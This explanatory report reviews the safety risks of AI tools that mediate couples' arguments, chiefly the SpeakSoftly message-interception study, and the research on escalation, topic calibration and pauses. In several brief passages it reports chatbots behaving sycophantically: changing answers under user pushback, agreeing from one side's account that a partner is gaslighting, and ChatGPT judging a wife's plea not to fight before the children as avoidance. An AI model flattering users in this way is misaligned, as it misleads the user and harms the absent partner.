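# Safety Risk Management for AI Tools That Mediate Couples' Conflicts

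## The tools, their users and the three risks

A conflict tool is any language-model system that helps partners conduct, prepare for or understand a disagreement. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text, so they fit easily into an argument that a couple is already having by text message. Some people paste a partner's messages into a general chatbot and ask what they mean. Others have tried software that researchers built for the purpose. Some of it lets people practise a hard conversation, some holds back an angry message before it is sent, and some joins the couple's group chat as a third participant.

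Managing the safety risks of such a tool means identifying the harm it could do, choosing features and rules to reduce that harm, and then checking how much remains. Every step is harder with couples because the software's mistakes affect two people, often only one of whom chose to use it, and its only information about the relationship is what somebody types.

Research on these tools is young. Jung and Park (2025), in *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships*, searched psychological, medical and computing databases for empirical studies of chatbots that dealt with couples' relationships. They narrowed 1,295 records to 12 studies. Only one study used generative AI, in a chatbot for negotiating a divorce. Most of the others used chatbots that ran on fixed rules, so their results are weak evidence about software that composes a new answer each time.

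### Four kinds of tool

The tools differ mainly in who uses the software, and when. Jung and Park borrow a distinction from couple therapy between three modes. In the individual mode, one partner takes part alone; in the concurrent mode, both partners work with the same therapist or program separately; in the conjoint mode, they work with it together. Seven of their 12 studies used the individual mode.

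The most familiar conflict tool is a general chatbot advising one partner. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a typical case in which a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched back and forth between answers after the user objected. The later Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The person who received the texts had no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. The chatbot therefore works from one partner's account, with nobody to dispute it.

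A rehearsal tool also serves one partner, away from the live argument. Chun, Zhang and Xia (2025), in *ConflictLens*, describe a prototype that works in three stages:

- The user uploads screenshots of a real quarrel. The model estimates how each partner behaves in conflict, using a 13-item questionnaire whose scores the user can correct, and then assigns each of them a style: avoidant, validating, volatile or hostile.
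- The model writes a 15-turn argument between two people with those styles, on an ordinary subject such as household habits. The user labels each line with one of 11 negative behaviours and learns which labels were right.
- The user takes over one side of the argument, or restarts it from a point the program recommends. The model plays the partner and suggests better wording along the way.

The three relationship researchers who had advised on the design of ConflictLens each tried it for half an hour with a screenshot from a reality television show, and they found the dialogues realistic. That is a reasonable first check on a prototype, but it doesn't show whether practising against a simulated partner changes how people argue with the real one. The simulation is a guess based on a few screenshots that one partner selected, and Chun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not confirmed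 that it resembles real conversations.

The third kind of tool works during the argument, through message interception. The software holds a message that it classifies as aggressive and shows the sender a prompt before delivery. An example is SpeakSoftly, a chat application that Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built and tried out with 18 couples. Both partners write in the same chat while each gets private help from the same program, so SpeakSoftly is closest to the concurrent mode.

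The last type of tool is a mediator that both partners address. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, put a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 into Telegram group chats with 36 couples. It asked both partners personal questions and, in its fullest version, prompted each to respond to what the other had revealed. It moved on only when one of them called it, did not tell the couple what to decide, and returned questions about the relationship to them. It falls just outside the definition of a conflict tool because Jiang and colleagues limited it to good memories and everyday hopes, deliberately leaving out conflict and trauma to lower the risk of distress.

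AI has also mediated open disputes, though in research on disputes in general. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave disputants an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human novices did. The evidence that it also helped people find deals that benefited both sides was marginally significant.

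Designers disagree about whether an AI mediator should address both partners openly or help each one privately. Chan and colleagues argue against putting a chatbot between partners as an open third party, because couples may treat it as a referee and compete over who is right, which would increase the hostility it was meant to reduce. Couples may also lose the habit of settling things themselves. Hale and Gratch's result gives some reason to doubt that an AI mediator must inflame a dispute, but they compared it only with novices, and a quarrel between people who share a home and a history may go differently from a dispute in an experiment. Private mediation also has a drawback, because a SpeakSoftly user cannot see what the program has just suggested to the other partner, whereas both partners in a group chat can read everything the mediator writes.

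### How many people use them

Figures on use exist only for general chatbots. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A Claude model classified about 38,000 of these, roughly 6%, as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives rather than for facts or general opinions. Of those, 12% were mainly about relationships, which is some 4,500 conversations, or about 0.7% of the filtered sample. The model may have misclassified some conversations, and Claude's users are not representative of the public.

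The share looks far larger for ChatGPT, but the source is less authoritative. On 29 November 2026 the New York Times published "A.I. Is His Wingman", a report by Kashmir Hill that cited an internal OpenAI document. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the main finding that users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and that nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same two figures. An OpenAI employee gave the document to the newspaper, and the company has not published these statistics itself.

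Taken at face value, OpenAI's numbers mean that around 7% of ChatGPT conversations deal with problems between people, about ten times the Claude share. Different definitions probably explain some of that gap. "Interpersonal problems" can include problems with a boss or a sister, and "life advice" may be a broader category than Anthropic's. Neither company counted arguments between partners. Anthropic's relationship conversations include people hoping to find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness, and the main subject of Hill's report, a hedge-fund worker in his twenties, uses chatbots mostly for dating. He asks them to interpret messages from the women he meets, and he uploads transcripts of his dates to Claude for analysis.

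The figures do show a mismatch between use and research. Even a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic is a very large number of conversations, and nearly all of them involve the first kind of tool, which one partner uses alone. Only a few dozen couples have used the tools that were designed for couples and have published accounts of their safety measures.

### SpeakSoftly step by step

SpeakSoftly is relevant here because Chan and colleagues published an explicit risk plan along with its design. They first interviewed nine people who already knew some communication technique and had tried it with a partner. Typically, a small misunderstanding had grown, they had become angry, and they had forgotten the technique when they needed it. SpeakSoftly therefore intervenes when the user is about to send a message, after it is written but before the partner has read it.

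The program teaches a technique called Nonviolent Communication. The clinical psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed it as a way of saying difficult things in four parts: what happened, without judgement; what the speaker feels; which need lies behind the feeling; and a specific request that the other person can refuse without punishment. The technique treats anger as the sign of an unmet need mixed with a judgement about somebody, so the speaker is meant to name the need and drop the judgement.

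In use, the program works as follows.

1. Both partners log in to a web page and write to each other in a shared chat room.
2. When one of them presses send, the program holds the message and passes it to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast language model from Google. The model decides whether the message contains verbal aggression, which its instructions define as personal judgements, labelling, commands or accusations.
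3. If it finds none, the message goes out at once. If it finds some, a pop-up appears on the sender's screen. The partner sees nothing.
4. In the fuller versions of the program, the pop-up goes through the four parts of Nonviolent Communication as they apply to this message and suggests a rewording.
5. The sender can adopt the suggestion, change it, or press a skip button, which delivers the original message immediately. The program never sends its own version.

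Suppose someone whose partner has forgotten their anniversary types, "You are so selfish, you never remember anything that matters to me." The message contains a label and an accusation, so the program should hold it. A suggestion in the spirit of the method might be, "Yesterday was our anniversary and we didn't mention it. I felt hurt, because I need to know it matters to you too. Could we have dinner on Friday?" The definition also covers commands, which, read literally, include reasonable messages such as "Stop going through my phone."

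A second feature runs only when either partner clicks a robot icon. The model then reads the 20 most recent messages and returns a private analysis. The analysis quotes lines from the chat and suggests what each partner may be feeling and which needs may be behind the complaints.

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave the last step to the sender. They worry about what other researchers have called "Empathy Fog", the doubt about how much care a sender put into a message once software may have written it. Their design reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a sender can still adopt the suggested wording unchanged and the partner cannot tell.

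Chan and colleagues built three versions to compare how much help is useful. The Basic Reminder shows only a fixed notice that the program has detected verbal aggression. The Neutral Guide adds the rewording and the analysis on request, in a robotic tone. The Empathetic Guide provides the same help in a warm tone, and gives users a thumbs-up and points on a private scoreboard when they revise a held message. Participants found the Empathetic Guide the most effective overall, although some preferred the shorter Neutral Guide in real quarrels.

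### Three risks

Verbal escalation is a run of exchanges in which each partner answers hostility with equal or greater hostility. A single insult met with silence does not qualify, nor does a long, heated disagreement without personal attacks. One interviewee told Chan and colleagues about being only a little angry at first, but both sides held to their opinions and the talk ended in swearing and personal attacks. A conflict tool can contribute to escalation by drawing an argument into text, where tone of voice is missing and people misread each other. It may also give one partner a sharper reply or a verdict to quote at the other.

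Exposure of sensitive disclosures occurs when something a person reveals while using a tool reaches someone they did not mean to tell. The recipient might be the partner, the company that runs the model, a researcher, or a stranger after a data leak. The risk is worse in arguments than in most uses of a chatbot because much of what people write in them concerns the other person. Someone who uploads a quarrel to ConflictLens also uploads their partner's half, so Chun and colleagues recommend that future versions obtain consent from both partners.

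Inappropriate advice is guidance that does not suit the couple's situation, however kind or sensible it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, based only on the user's account. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence supports, and Anthropic's classifier detected it in a quarter of relationship conversations. Advice can also be inappropriate without being sycophantic. For example, a polite rewording that asks for more understanding may be the wrong suggestion for someone who is afraid of the partner who will read it.

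The three risks vary with the kind of tool. A chatbot that advises one partner is most exposed to the risk of getting only one side of the story. A mediator gets both sides, but each partner immediately sees anything the other tells it in the group chat. SpeakSoftly carries all three risks because it hosts the quarrel, processes the text and suggests wording. Reducing one risk can also increase another. A model that has a couple's messages from the past year might give better advice than one that has only the last 20, but it would also hold much more of their private information.

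### Safeguards and what they leave behind

A safeguard is a design choice or rule meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. For example, a gate at the top of the stairs makes a toddler less likely to fall, and thick carpet makes a fall less harmful. The residual risk is that someone leaves the gate open or the child learns to climb it. That risk depends on how the household behaves, so it can't be judged from the gate alone. A safeguard can also add a small hazard of its own, such as an adult tripping over the gate in the dark.

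Chan and colleagues' risk plan for SpeakSoftly covers a study in two phases. Couples first held simulated arguments on subjects agreed beforehand, then had four weeks in which they could use the program for real ones. For the simulated arguments, the plan allowed only subjects of moderate intensity (topic calibration) and set a one-day cooling-off period between sessions. In the real-life phase, use was voluntary, couples could take any conversation elsewhere, and they had to report to the researchers immediately after each conflict. The plan also lists the program's reminders to pause and its prompt constraints, which are written instructions that limit what the model may say or when it may intervene.

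## Verbal escalation and topic calibration

Verbal escalation happens across an exchange, so nobody can identify it from a single message. Suppose Ruth and Owen are arguing by text about money. Ruth writes that she is furious about having to cover the rent again, which expresses anger but doesn't attack Owen. He answers that they agreed to split the rent differently, and they argue about that for an hour. So far, this is an unpleasant disagreement. It becomes escalation when Owen calls Ruth a control freak, she calls him a parasite, and he starts looking for a worse insult.

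Abuse is separate from verbal escalation, although the two can occur together. *When does verbal aggression in relationships covary with physical violence?*, a study of 431 couples, starts from the observation that psychological aggression is common in relationships, but only some psychologically aggressive couples are also physically violent. A shouting match is therefore weak evidence of violence. Not shouting is also weak evidence that a couple is safe, because coercive control may involve no insults, and a partner who is afraid to answer back won't send a run of hostile replies. McCurry, May and Donaldson (2024), in *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, distinguish reactive aggression, which is impulsive and highly emotional, from systematic abuse, which is less impulsive. This distinction matters for SpeakSoftly because its pop-up helps senders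 who would regret a message after a moment's thought, and someone who makes threats deliberately may not regret them.

### How an argument feeds itself

The simplest explanation of escalation is retaliation. *Dating Aggression and Observed Behaviors in a Nonconflictual Situation* describes "negative reciprocity" in aggressive couples, meaning that one partner's hostility makes the other more likely to turn hostile. These couples also take longer than others to end such exchanges. Chan and colleagues' *A conflict escalation comparison* cites Sowan (2024) for a correlation between one partner's verbal aggression and the other's. Sowan surveyed 165 women, so the reports of both partners' aggression came from only one partner.

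Under a bolder theory, the Violence Escalation Cycle, hostility rises at every turn. A person who feels wronged retaliates a little more harshly, and the partner sees this as a fresh injustice and does the same. McCurry and colleagues tested this on 52 couples, who stood face to face and played 30 rounds of a reaction-time game. The winner of each round chose how loud a burst of noise to send to the loser's headphones, from 75 to 110 decibels. Partners retaliated but did not escalate. Angry or disgusted expressions were associated with louder blasts, and the association was stronger when both partners showed them.

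Most of the players were students who had been together for about eight months, and a noise game gives a couple little reason to bring up old grievances. Real quarrels may well get harsher with each reply, even though the game did not. The result is still useful, because an exchange of insults can be long and damaging even if no insult is worse than the last. The definition of escalation used here therefore includes equally harsh replies as well as harsher ones.

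Hostility can also persist because it is rewarded. According to coercion theory, somebody who turns nasty and sees the other person back down learns to do it again, while the person who backs down learns that giving in ends the unpleasantness. In *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026) filmed 209 couples aged 14 to 18 and looked for moments when one partner's hostility rose and the other's then fell. The more a couple's arguments rewarded hostility in this way, the more psychological and physical aggression their relationship had. This is a correlation, so it can't show that the rewards caused the aggression.

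Chan and colleagues interviewed a woman who described something very similar. Her partner made excuses for forgetting their anniversary. She said she has a habit of threatening to break up in such moments because he then realises it is serious and apologises profusely.

If a conflict tool persuades the calmer partner to reply gently to a threat, the argument ends sooner, but the reply also rewards the threat. A designer who measured success by how quickly arguments ended would count that as a good result.

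Text messages are easy to misread, especially when people are already upset, and some people are more prone to misreading them than others. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with lower self-esteem judged a conflict discussion more harshly after having it by instant messenger than face to face. Writing does have the advantage that people can take time before replying, but couples lose this advantage when they reply within seconds.

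### The referee problem

A third party's verdict gives partners something new to compete for. According to Chan and colleagues, Jeffrey Rubin warned in *Third Party Intervention in Family Conflict* (1985) that an outsider can destabilise a pair and make them compete, especially when one of them thinks the outsider has taken a side. Some partners still want an outsider to judge. One SpeakSoftly participant wanted to show the couple's chat history to a friend who could decide who was right, but her partner objected because it was private.

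Human third parties have a mixed record in family conflicts. *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict* (Vuchinich, Emery and Cassidy, 1988) examined 176 verbal conflicts recorded at dinner in 52 families. Many were probably minor, since two objections in a row were enough to count. Another family member joined in 67 of the conflicts. They took sides about half the time and were about as likely to try to keep the argument going as to try to end it. In 45 of these 67 conflicts, the family dropped the subject unresolved, and only 7 ended in a compromise.

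An outsider doesn't necessarily make an argument worse, at least when the outsider is a relative who has heard all of it. A general chatbot usually gets only one partner's account.

Reports of chatbots making quarrels worse are mostly anecdotes. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI to Attack Their Partners*, Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who believe that a chatbot played a key role in ending their marriage or long-term relationship. In one recording, a woman is driving with her wife and their two young children in the car. She describes her complaints to ChatGPT's voice mode and asks it to answer as if "a million therapists" were weighing in. ChatGPT replies, loudly, that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses unfair and emotionally harmful. It calls her wife's request not to fight in front of the children "avoidance through boundaries".

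Other interviewees described a partner bringing printed or quoted verdicts into the argument. One woman said her husband cited ChatGPT in couples counselling when the counsellor challenged him, and then refused to go back. Another received page after page of generated text disputing what she had told her husband. Several people said they felt "ganged up on".

These stories suggest two ways a chatbot can add to escalation. It can turn one partner's complaint into what sounds like an independent expert opinion, which the accused partner has no way to question. It can also let one partner generate, in a moment, 30 pages of attacks that the other needs an evening to answer.

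How often this happens is unknown. Nearly all of Dupré's interviewees were going through a divorce, and most of the stories come from one side. Dupré also reviewed chat logs and court records, but those can't establish whether a marriage would have survived without the chatbot, and Dupré concedes that some of the relationships may have been bad and the advice sound. People can also dismiss a chatbot's judgment of them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that his girlfriend broke up with him by having ChatGPT explain how awful his behaviour was. He didn't think he had behaved awfully, so he wasn't too upset.

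SpeakSoftly shows its suggestions only to the person writing, so it avoids giving a public verdict. Chan and colleagues also cite Rubin's argument that a third party can help people save face. A user can soften a message because the program suggested it, without feeling that they have surrendered to their partner. But the partner doesn't see the suggestion, so this probably saves face mainly in the user's own eyes. A user could also misuse the program's analysis by sending their partner a screenshot of it, which would make the program a referee in their conflict.

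### Detecting escalation

Software that intervenes in an argument needs some way to decide when to do so. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early system for legal disputes that used a list of inflammatory words. If a message contained one, GPT-4 suggested a calmer version before the user sent it. Westermann and colleagues call the level of anger that should trigger an intervention "a policy decision". Setting that level involves a tradeoff, since a low threshold interrupts people who are merely upset and a high one lets real attacks through. A word list would also catch somebody swearing about a broken boiler but miss an insult that contains no listed word, such as "I suppose your mother taught you to forget birthdays."

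SpeakSoftly relies on a language model instead. Chan and colleagues publish the model's full instructions, which are to intervene as little as necessary and to treat most messages as normal, including "You'll be the death of me one day, hmph!" That is sensible for couples, who tease each other. But the instructions' four categories of aggression (personal judgements, labels, commands and accusations) leave gaps. Interviewees said that in anger they used "let's just break up" and "whatever" to hurt their partners, and neither phrase clearly fits any category.

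The instructions also differ between versions of the program. Those for the Basic Reminder and the Neutral Guide cover obvious sarcasm and taunts, while those for the Empathetic Guide leave them out, so the three versions may not have held back the same messages. Chan and colleagues evaluated the program through questionnaires and interviews, which show how people felt about the interruptions but not how many attacks the model missed.

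Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*. They gave GPT-4 transcripts of 1,782 disputes, one exchange at a time, and had it rate how serious the situation was from 1 to 10, without telling it how the disputes had ended. Its ratings averaged 5.51 for disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.16 for those the parties resolved. The ratings were also higher when the parties reported more frustration with each other.

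Hale and colleagues then compared the model with novices who had no training as mediators. The novices read the disputes and chose when to step in and what to say. For 20 disputes in which both the novice and the model had intervened, 106 observers compared the two interventions without knowing which was which. The observers preferred the model's interventions by 71 to 35 and rated their timing as more appropriate.

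The disputes were between strangers, not couples. They played a buyer and a seller who had fallen out over a basketball jersey, with a bonus if they reached a deal. Everything they knew about each other was in the transcript. Between Ruth and Owen, "Fine." might be the most hostile message of the evening, but only the two of them would know. The comparison also left out every dispute in which the model or the novice had stayed silent, so it cannot show how often the model interrupts for no reason. The observers were judging old transcripts, so the comparison did not test whether the model's message would have calmed anyone down.

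In a further experiment that came closer to live mediation, Hale and colleagues had human novices mediate 98 new disputes over the same jersey, then checked how closely each novice's timing matched what a later version of GPT-4 would have done. Among the half who matched it less well, 29% of disputes ended in deadlock, compared with 11% among the half who matched it better, though this link was not statistically significant. Calm disputes may also explain the link, because they tend to end well anyway. Neither the human nor the model steps in during a calm dispute, and this counts as perfect agreement. The study's other measure avoids this problem because it compared the reasons for intervening and excluded disputes in which the mediator never spoke. By that measure, mediators who agreed with the model had significantly fewer deadlocks.

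Even fairly old models can recognise when a dispute between strangers is going badly. Newer ones are probably better at it, but they still lack the history that gives a couple's words their meaning.

### Choosing the argument in advance

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding beforehand what a couple will argue about. Topic calibration means rating possible topics by intensity and using only the moderate ones. The SpeakSoftly study used topic calibration for its simulated arguments.

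1. Each partner separately listed subjects on which the couple might argue, leaving out any that they considered too sensitive or did not want to discuss.
2. The couple met the researchers online and rated each subject from 1 to 7 on three scales: how strongly it aroused their emotions, how much it threatened the relationship, and how sensitive it had been in the past.
3. The researchers averaged the two partners' scores. The result is out of 21, so each partner's score must be the total of three ratings.
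4. They dropped subjects with extreme scores and kept those in the middle. If a couple had fewer than eight suitable subjects, they rated and chose others from a standard list, which runs from pet care to in-laws, sex and past partners.

Each couple then discussed its assigned topics in four sessions of up to 16 minutes, one without intervention and one with each of the program's three versions. Totals can range from 3 to 21, so the middle of the scale is 12. The topics averaged 12.11 in the session without intervention and between 12.31 and 12.36 in the other three.

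The scores of 12.11 to 12.36 in Chan and colleagues' risk plan are averages for whole sessions, but the plan presents them as the scores of the chosen subjects, which makes the selection sound very strict. Individual subjects varied much more. The standard deviation in the Basic Reminder sessions was 3.93, so at least one subject must have scored roughly four points above or below the average, at around 16 or 8. Chan and colleagues don't say what score counted as extreme.

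The close match between the four averages shows that the sessions were about equally difficult, which the researchers needed to compare the versions fairly. The averages are less useful for assessing safety, because they describe the typical argument, and safety depends on the person who finds an argument hardest to bear.

### What an average can hide

Two invented subjects show the difference. The ratings are for emotional arousal, threat to the relationship and past sensitivity, in that order.

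| Subject | Ruth's ratings | Ruth's total | Owen's ratings | Owen's total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The washing-up | 5, 3, 4 | 12 | 5, 4, 4 | 13 | 12.5 |
| Owen's friendship with his ex | 7, 7, 7 | 21 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 12 |

Ruth and Owen both find the washing-up moderately annoying, so its average score of 12.5 represents them well. Owen's friendship with his ex has a slightly lower average of 12, exactly the middle of the range. That average fits neither partner, because Ruth gave the friendship the highest rating on every scale and Owen doesn't see a problem. The friendship may still be the more dangerous subject to discuss, because Owen is likely to make light of something that Ruth thinks could end the relationship.

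Chan and colleagues may have noticed cases like this and removed them, but they don't say whether they looked at each partner's total as well as the average, and the published method doesn't require it.

The individual veto solves part of the problem, because Ruth can leave the ex off her own list. But Owen, who finds the subject harmless, can put it on his, and the method as described gives Ruth no private way to veto it. She could object when the couple meets the researchers, but Owen might hear her. The subject could also come up through the standard list, which includes past partners.

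A better veto would come after the researchers had combined the two lists. Each partner could then privately strike out any subject without giving a reason. Owen might notice that his suggestion had disappeared, but he couldn't be sure why, because the researchers also drop subjects for being too mild.

Even a private veto only works if Ruth uses it, and she may not want to seem difficult. A cap on either partner's score would work without her having to refuse anything. For example, if the researchers excluded every subject that either partner scored above 16, they would keep the washing-up and drop the ex, whatever the average score.

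A cap on the total can still allow a subject that one partner finds very threatening. If Ruth rates a possible move to another city 4 for arousal, 7 for threat and 2 for past sensitivity, her total is only 13, even though she gave it the highest possible rating for threat to the relationship. The researchers would need a limit on the threat rating as well. These rules would rule out some usable subjects, particularly with people who give high ratings to everything. They also depend on honest answers, and somebody who is afraid of their partner may rate a frightening subject as harmless. A cap is easy to add and would clearly improve on the average alone, but the veto should stay, because a person may have reasons to avoid a subject that the ratings don't capture.

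Mitnick and colleagues wanted to observe serious conflict, so instead of selecting mild topics they used the three issues that each teenager had rated highest. Each couple spent ten minutes on each partner's set. To protect the couples, the researchers ended each visit with five minutes of conversation about good times in the relationship. Nobody has compared the two approaches, so there is no direct evidence that calibration prevents distress. The argument for calibration is that it should help and takes little effort. But it also limits what the research can show, because a tool that works on moderate arguments may not work on severe ones.

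### Real arguments

Topic calibration can protect people only when someone chooses the subject before the argument begins, as in laboratory sessions and rehearsal tools such as ConflictLens. Almost no other setting allows this, because real couples have usually started arguing by the time they open a chatbot or chat program.

Real arguments also change subject. One of Chan and colleagues' interviewees remembered the emotions from quarrels but had forgotten many of the reasons for them. She also described disagreeing with her partner about a Disneyland itinerary, which he took as an attempt to prove him wrong. Ruth and Owen could start arguing about the washing-up and move on to his ex within five messages. This could also happen in a laboratory, but there the session ends after 16 minutes and the couple can contact a researcher.

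When couples in the SpeakSoftly study later used the program for real conflicts, they rated the intensity of those conflicts at 13.16 on average, compared with 12.20 for the simulated ones. This difference of about one point is modest on a scale from 3 to 21. The true gap is probably larger, because only 14 people completed this phase and they were free to keep their most sensitive arguments away from the program. Either average could also include individual conflicts rated 21, the maximum.

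Chan and colleagues propose that a future version adjust its advice to the intensity of the argument as it happens. The program would estimate intensity from the number and severity of recent aggressive messages, and would give shorter, plainer advice when it was high. This would be a kind of calibration during live use, but it would depend on the same detection that misses "whatever".

Part of the laboratory method could also carry over directly. Before any quarrel, each partner could privately list subjects on which they want no suggestions from the program. A model can recognise that a conversation has turned to Owen's ex much more easily than it can judge how hostile the conversation has become. The drawback is that the program would hold a list of each partner's most sensitive subjects.

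## Pauses and cooling-off periods

Software can still slow an argument down after it has started, when it is too late to choose a milder subject. A cooling-off period is any imposed or agreed delay before an argument or a session continues. People easily confuse three such delays, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

- A pause of seconds comes between writing a message and sending it. Its purpose is to stop people acting on impulse, and it mainly protects the partner who would have read the message.
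- A break of minutes or hours interrupts an argument that the couple intends to resume. It gives both partners time to calm down physically and to think.
- A gap of a day or more separates the sessions of a study. It spares participants from having one arranged argument on top of another, and it keeps the after-effects of one session out of the measurements from the next.

SpeakSoftly's pop-up creates a pause of seconds, and its study had a one-day gap between simulated arguments. The program has no feature for a break of minutes or hours, so couples who needed one had to arrange it themselves.

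### The day between sessions

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for the one-day gap. In their risk plan, they present it as time for emotional recovery, so that distress from one argument doesn't add to distress from the next. They also call it a "washout", a term from drug trials, in which researchers wait for one drug to leave the body before testing another. As a washout, the gap kept the effects of one version of the program out of the session with the next.

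A day is a sensible guess at how long emotional recovery takes, but Chan and colleagues describe no check that partners had calmed down before a new session. A couple could also carry on the same argument at home as soon as the session ended.

A day between sessions may clear a bad mood, but a later session will still partly measure what participants learned in an earlier one. One participant hadn't thought their words were harsh until the program pointed them out, and then avoided those phrases in later conflicts, which is good for the couple but affects later measurements.

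The gap also protects only study participants. Someone using a conflict tool at home may have three arguments in one evening, with no researcher to space them out.

### What the SpeakSoftly experiment found

Chan and colleagues recruited 42 people from couples who often had hostile arguments by text. Three couples withdrew because of scheduling conflicts, and the researchers excluded five more people whose screens were too small. The remaining 31 had an average age under 24.

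Each couple argued once without intervention, once with the Basic Reminder (a fixed warning), once with the Neutral Guide (which adds suggested rewording) and once with the Empathetic Guide (which adds warmth, praise and points). After each discussion, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to answer questions about the program, their own behaviour, their thoughts and feelings, and their relationship.

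The researchers randomised the order and balanced it across couples, so that no version always had the advantage of coming last. One of their descriptions, however, mentions doing this only for the program's three versions. If the session without intervention always came first, some of the later improvement could have come from practice at arguing in a chat window as part of a study.

The table gives the median score for each session. Chan and colleagues first tested whether people's scores differed across the four sessions, then compared the sessions in pairs. They corrected the p-values for the number of pairs, because enough comparisons will produce a few differences by chance.

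| Self-rated outcome | No intervention | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide | Significant differences, with corrected p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the system | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | Empathetic above none (p < .001) and above Basic (p = .002) |
| Perceived effectiveness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Empathetic above none (p = .017) |
| Behaviour and interaction | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 | 5.71 | Empathetic above none (p = .002) and above Basic (p = .003); Neutral above none (p = .012) |
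| Thoughts and emotions | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 | Empathetic above none (p = .008) and above Basic (p = .003) |
| Quality of the relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.67 | Empathetic above none (p = .004); Neutral above none (p = .047) |

The four medians for perceived effectiveness are identical, but one difference is statistically significant. This can happen because the test compares each person's own scores with one another, and many people can rate one version higher without changing the group's median.

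The Basic Reminder was not significantly better than no intervention on any of the five measures. Both versions that suggested a rewording did better than no intervention on behaviour, by 0.71 of a point.

These differences are modest and come from self-ratings by participants who knew which version they had just used. A friendly program that praises its users may get better ratings for that reason alone. The 31 participants also came from only 16 couples. Partners who have just had the same conversation will often rate it alike, so the study contains less independent information than one with 31 unrelated participants.

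The arguments were not always sincere either. One participant deliberately typed the kind of aggressive language they would use in a real conflict, and valued seeing how the program would rephrase it. This is a good way to learn from the program, but it doesn't test whether the program can stop a furious person.

The four weeks of real use can't fill this gap because 14 people completed them, which Chan and colleagues judged too few for statistical comparison. Every score in the table therefore comes from the simulated arguments.

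### Does a pause need advice?

Chan and colleagues conclude that interrupting people is not enough without guidance on what to do next. They explain this with psychologist James Gross's distinction between two ways of managing an emotion, reappraisal and suppression. Reappraisal means seeing the situation differently before the emotion has fully formed. Suppression means hiding an emotion that is already there. In Gross's research, suppression did not reduce the feeling and made people's memory worse.

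Suppose Owen has just written that Ruth is selfish about money. If the program only warns him, he may delete "selfish" while still believing it, which is suppression. If the program suggests that Ruth may be frightened about the rent, he has another way to understand her message and may become less angry as well as more polite.

This idea has some independent support. *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal* (Finkel et al., 2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which reappraising a conflict from a third party's point of view left people less angry than dwelling on it or receiving no instructions.

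The explanation is plausible, but the SpeakSoftly experiment doesn't establish it. A non-significant result means that the data can't rule out chance, not that the warning had no effect. The median for behaviour was 0.29 higher with the Basic Reminder than without intervention, a difference in the right direction. Chan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so an experiment with 31 people could easily miss a small benefit, especially after the correction for multiple comparisons.

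The Neutral Guide did not significantly outperform the Basic Reminder on any measure either. This comparison comes closest to testing the value of advice. Only the Empathetic Guide did significantly better than the Basic Reminder, and it differed in tone, praise and points as well as content.

The length of the pause is another possible explanation. Reading a paragraph takes longer than reading a short warning, so the versions with advice probably also produced longer pauses. No session had a long pause without advice, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of the advice.

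A much larger experiment on Twitter suggests that a plain prompt can have a small effect. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) randomly selected users to receive a prompt when they were about to post something offensive. The prompt asked them to reconsider but did not suggest other wording. These users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets afterwards, and the tweets that had triggered a prompt drew fewer offensive replies.

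An effect of 6% would be almost impossible to detect in a study the size of SpeakSoftly's. Even with that effect, most of the offensive tweets still went out. Twitter users were writing in public, often to strangers, and may have worried about their reputation or their account. Someone writing to a partner has different worries, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for couples.

### Five seconds between partners

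McCurry and colleagues used their noise-blast game to test the effect of waiting without advice. In some couples, the winner of a round could choose the volume immediately. In others, the computer made the winner wait 5, 10 or 15 seconds first.

Waiting led to quieter blasts when people were angry. In rounds where the winner's face showed strong anger or disgust, the average blast was 5.58 on an eight-step scale without a wait and 3.69 after one. When the winner showed little negative emotion, the averages were almost the same, at 3.59 and 3.63. McCurry and colleagues found no significant difference between waits of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. They then repeated the experiment with 29 new couples and a 10-second wait, and again found quieter blasts in the angry rounds, though the effect was smaller.

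The comparison of angry rounds probably overstates the effect of the wait. The researchers judged anger from the winner's face at the moment of choosing, after the wait had already calmed some people down, so the remaining angry rounds may have been a different mix from the angry rounds without a wait. Across all rounds, the wait lowered the volume by only about a third of a step. That is a fairer estimate, but it looks more certain than it is because the calculation treats some 1,550 rounds from 52 couples as separate observations.

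Players who waited longer than they had to chose quieter blasts. McCurry and colleagues take this as a sign that voluntary breaks work too. It could equally mean that people who are already calm are in less of a hurry.

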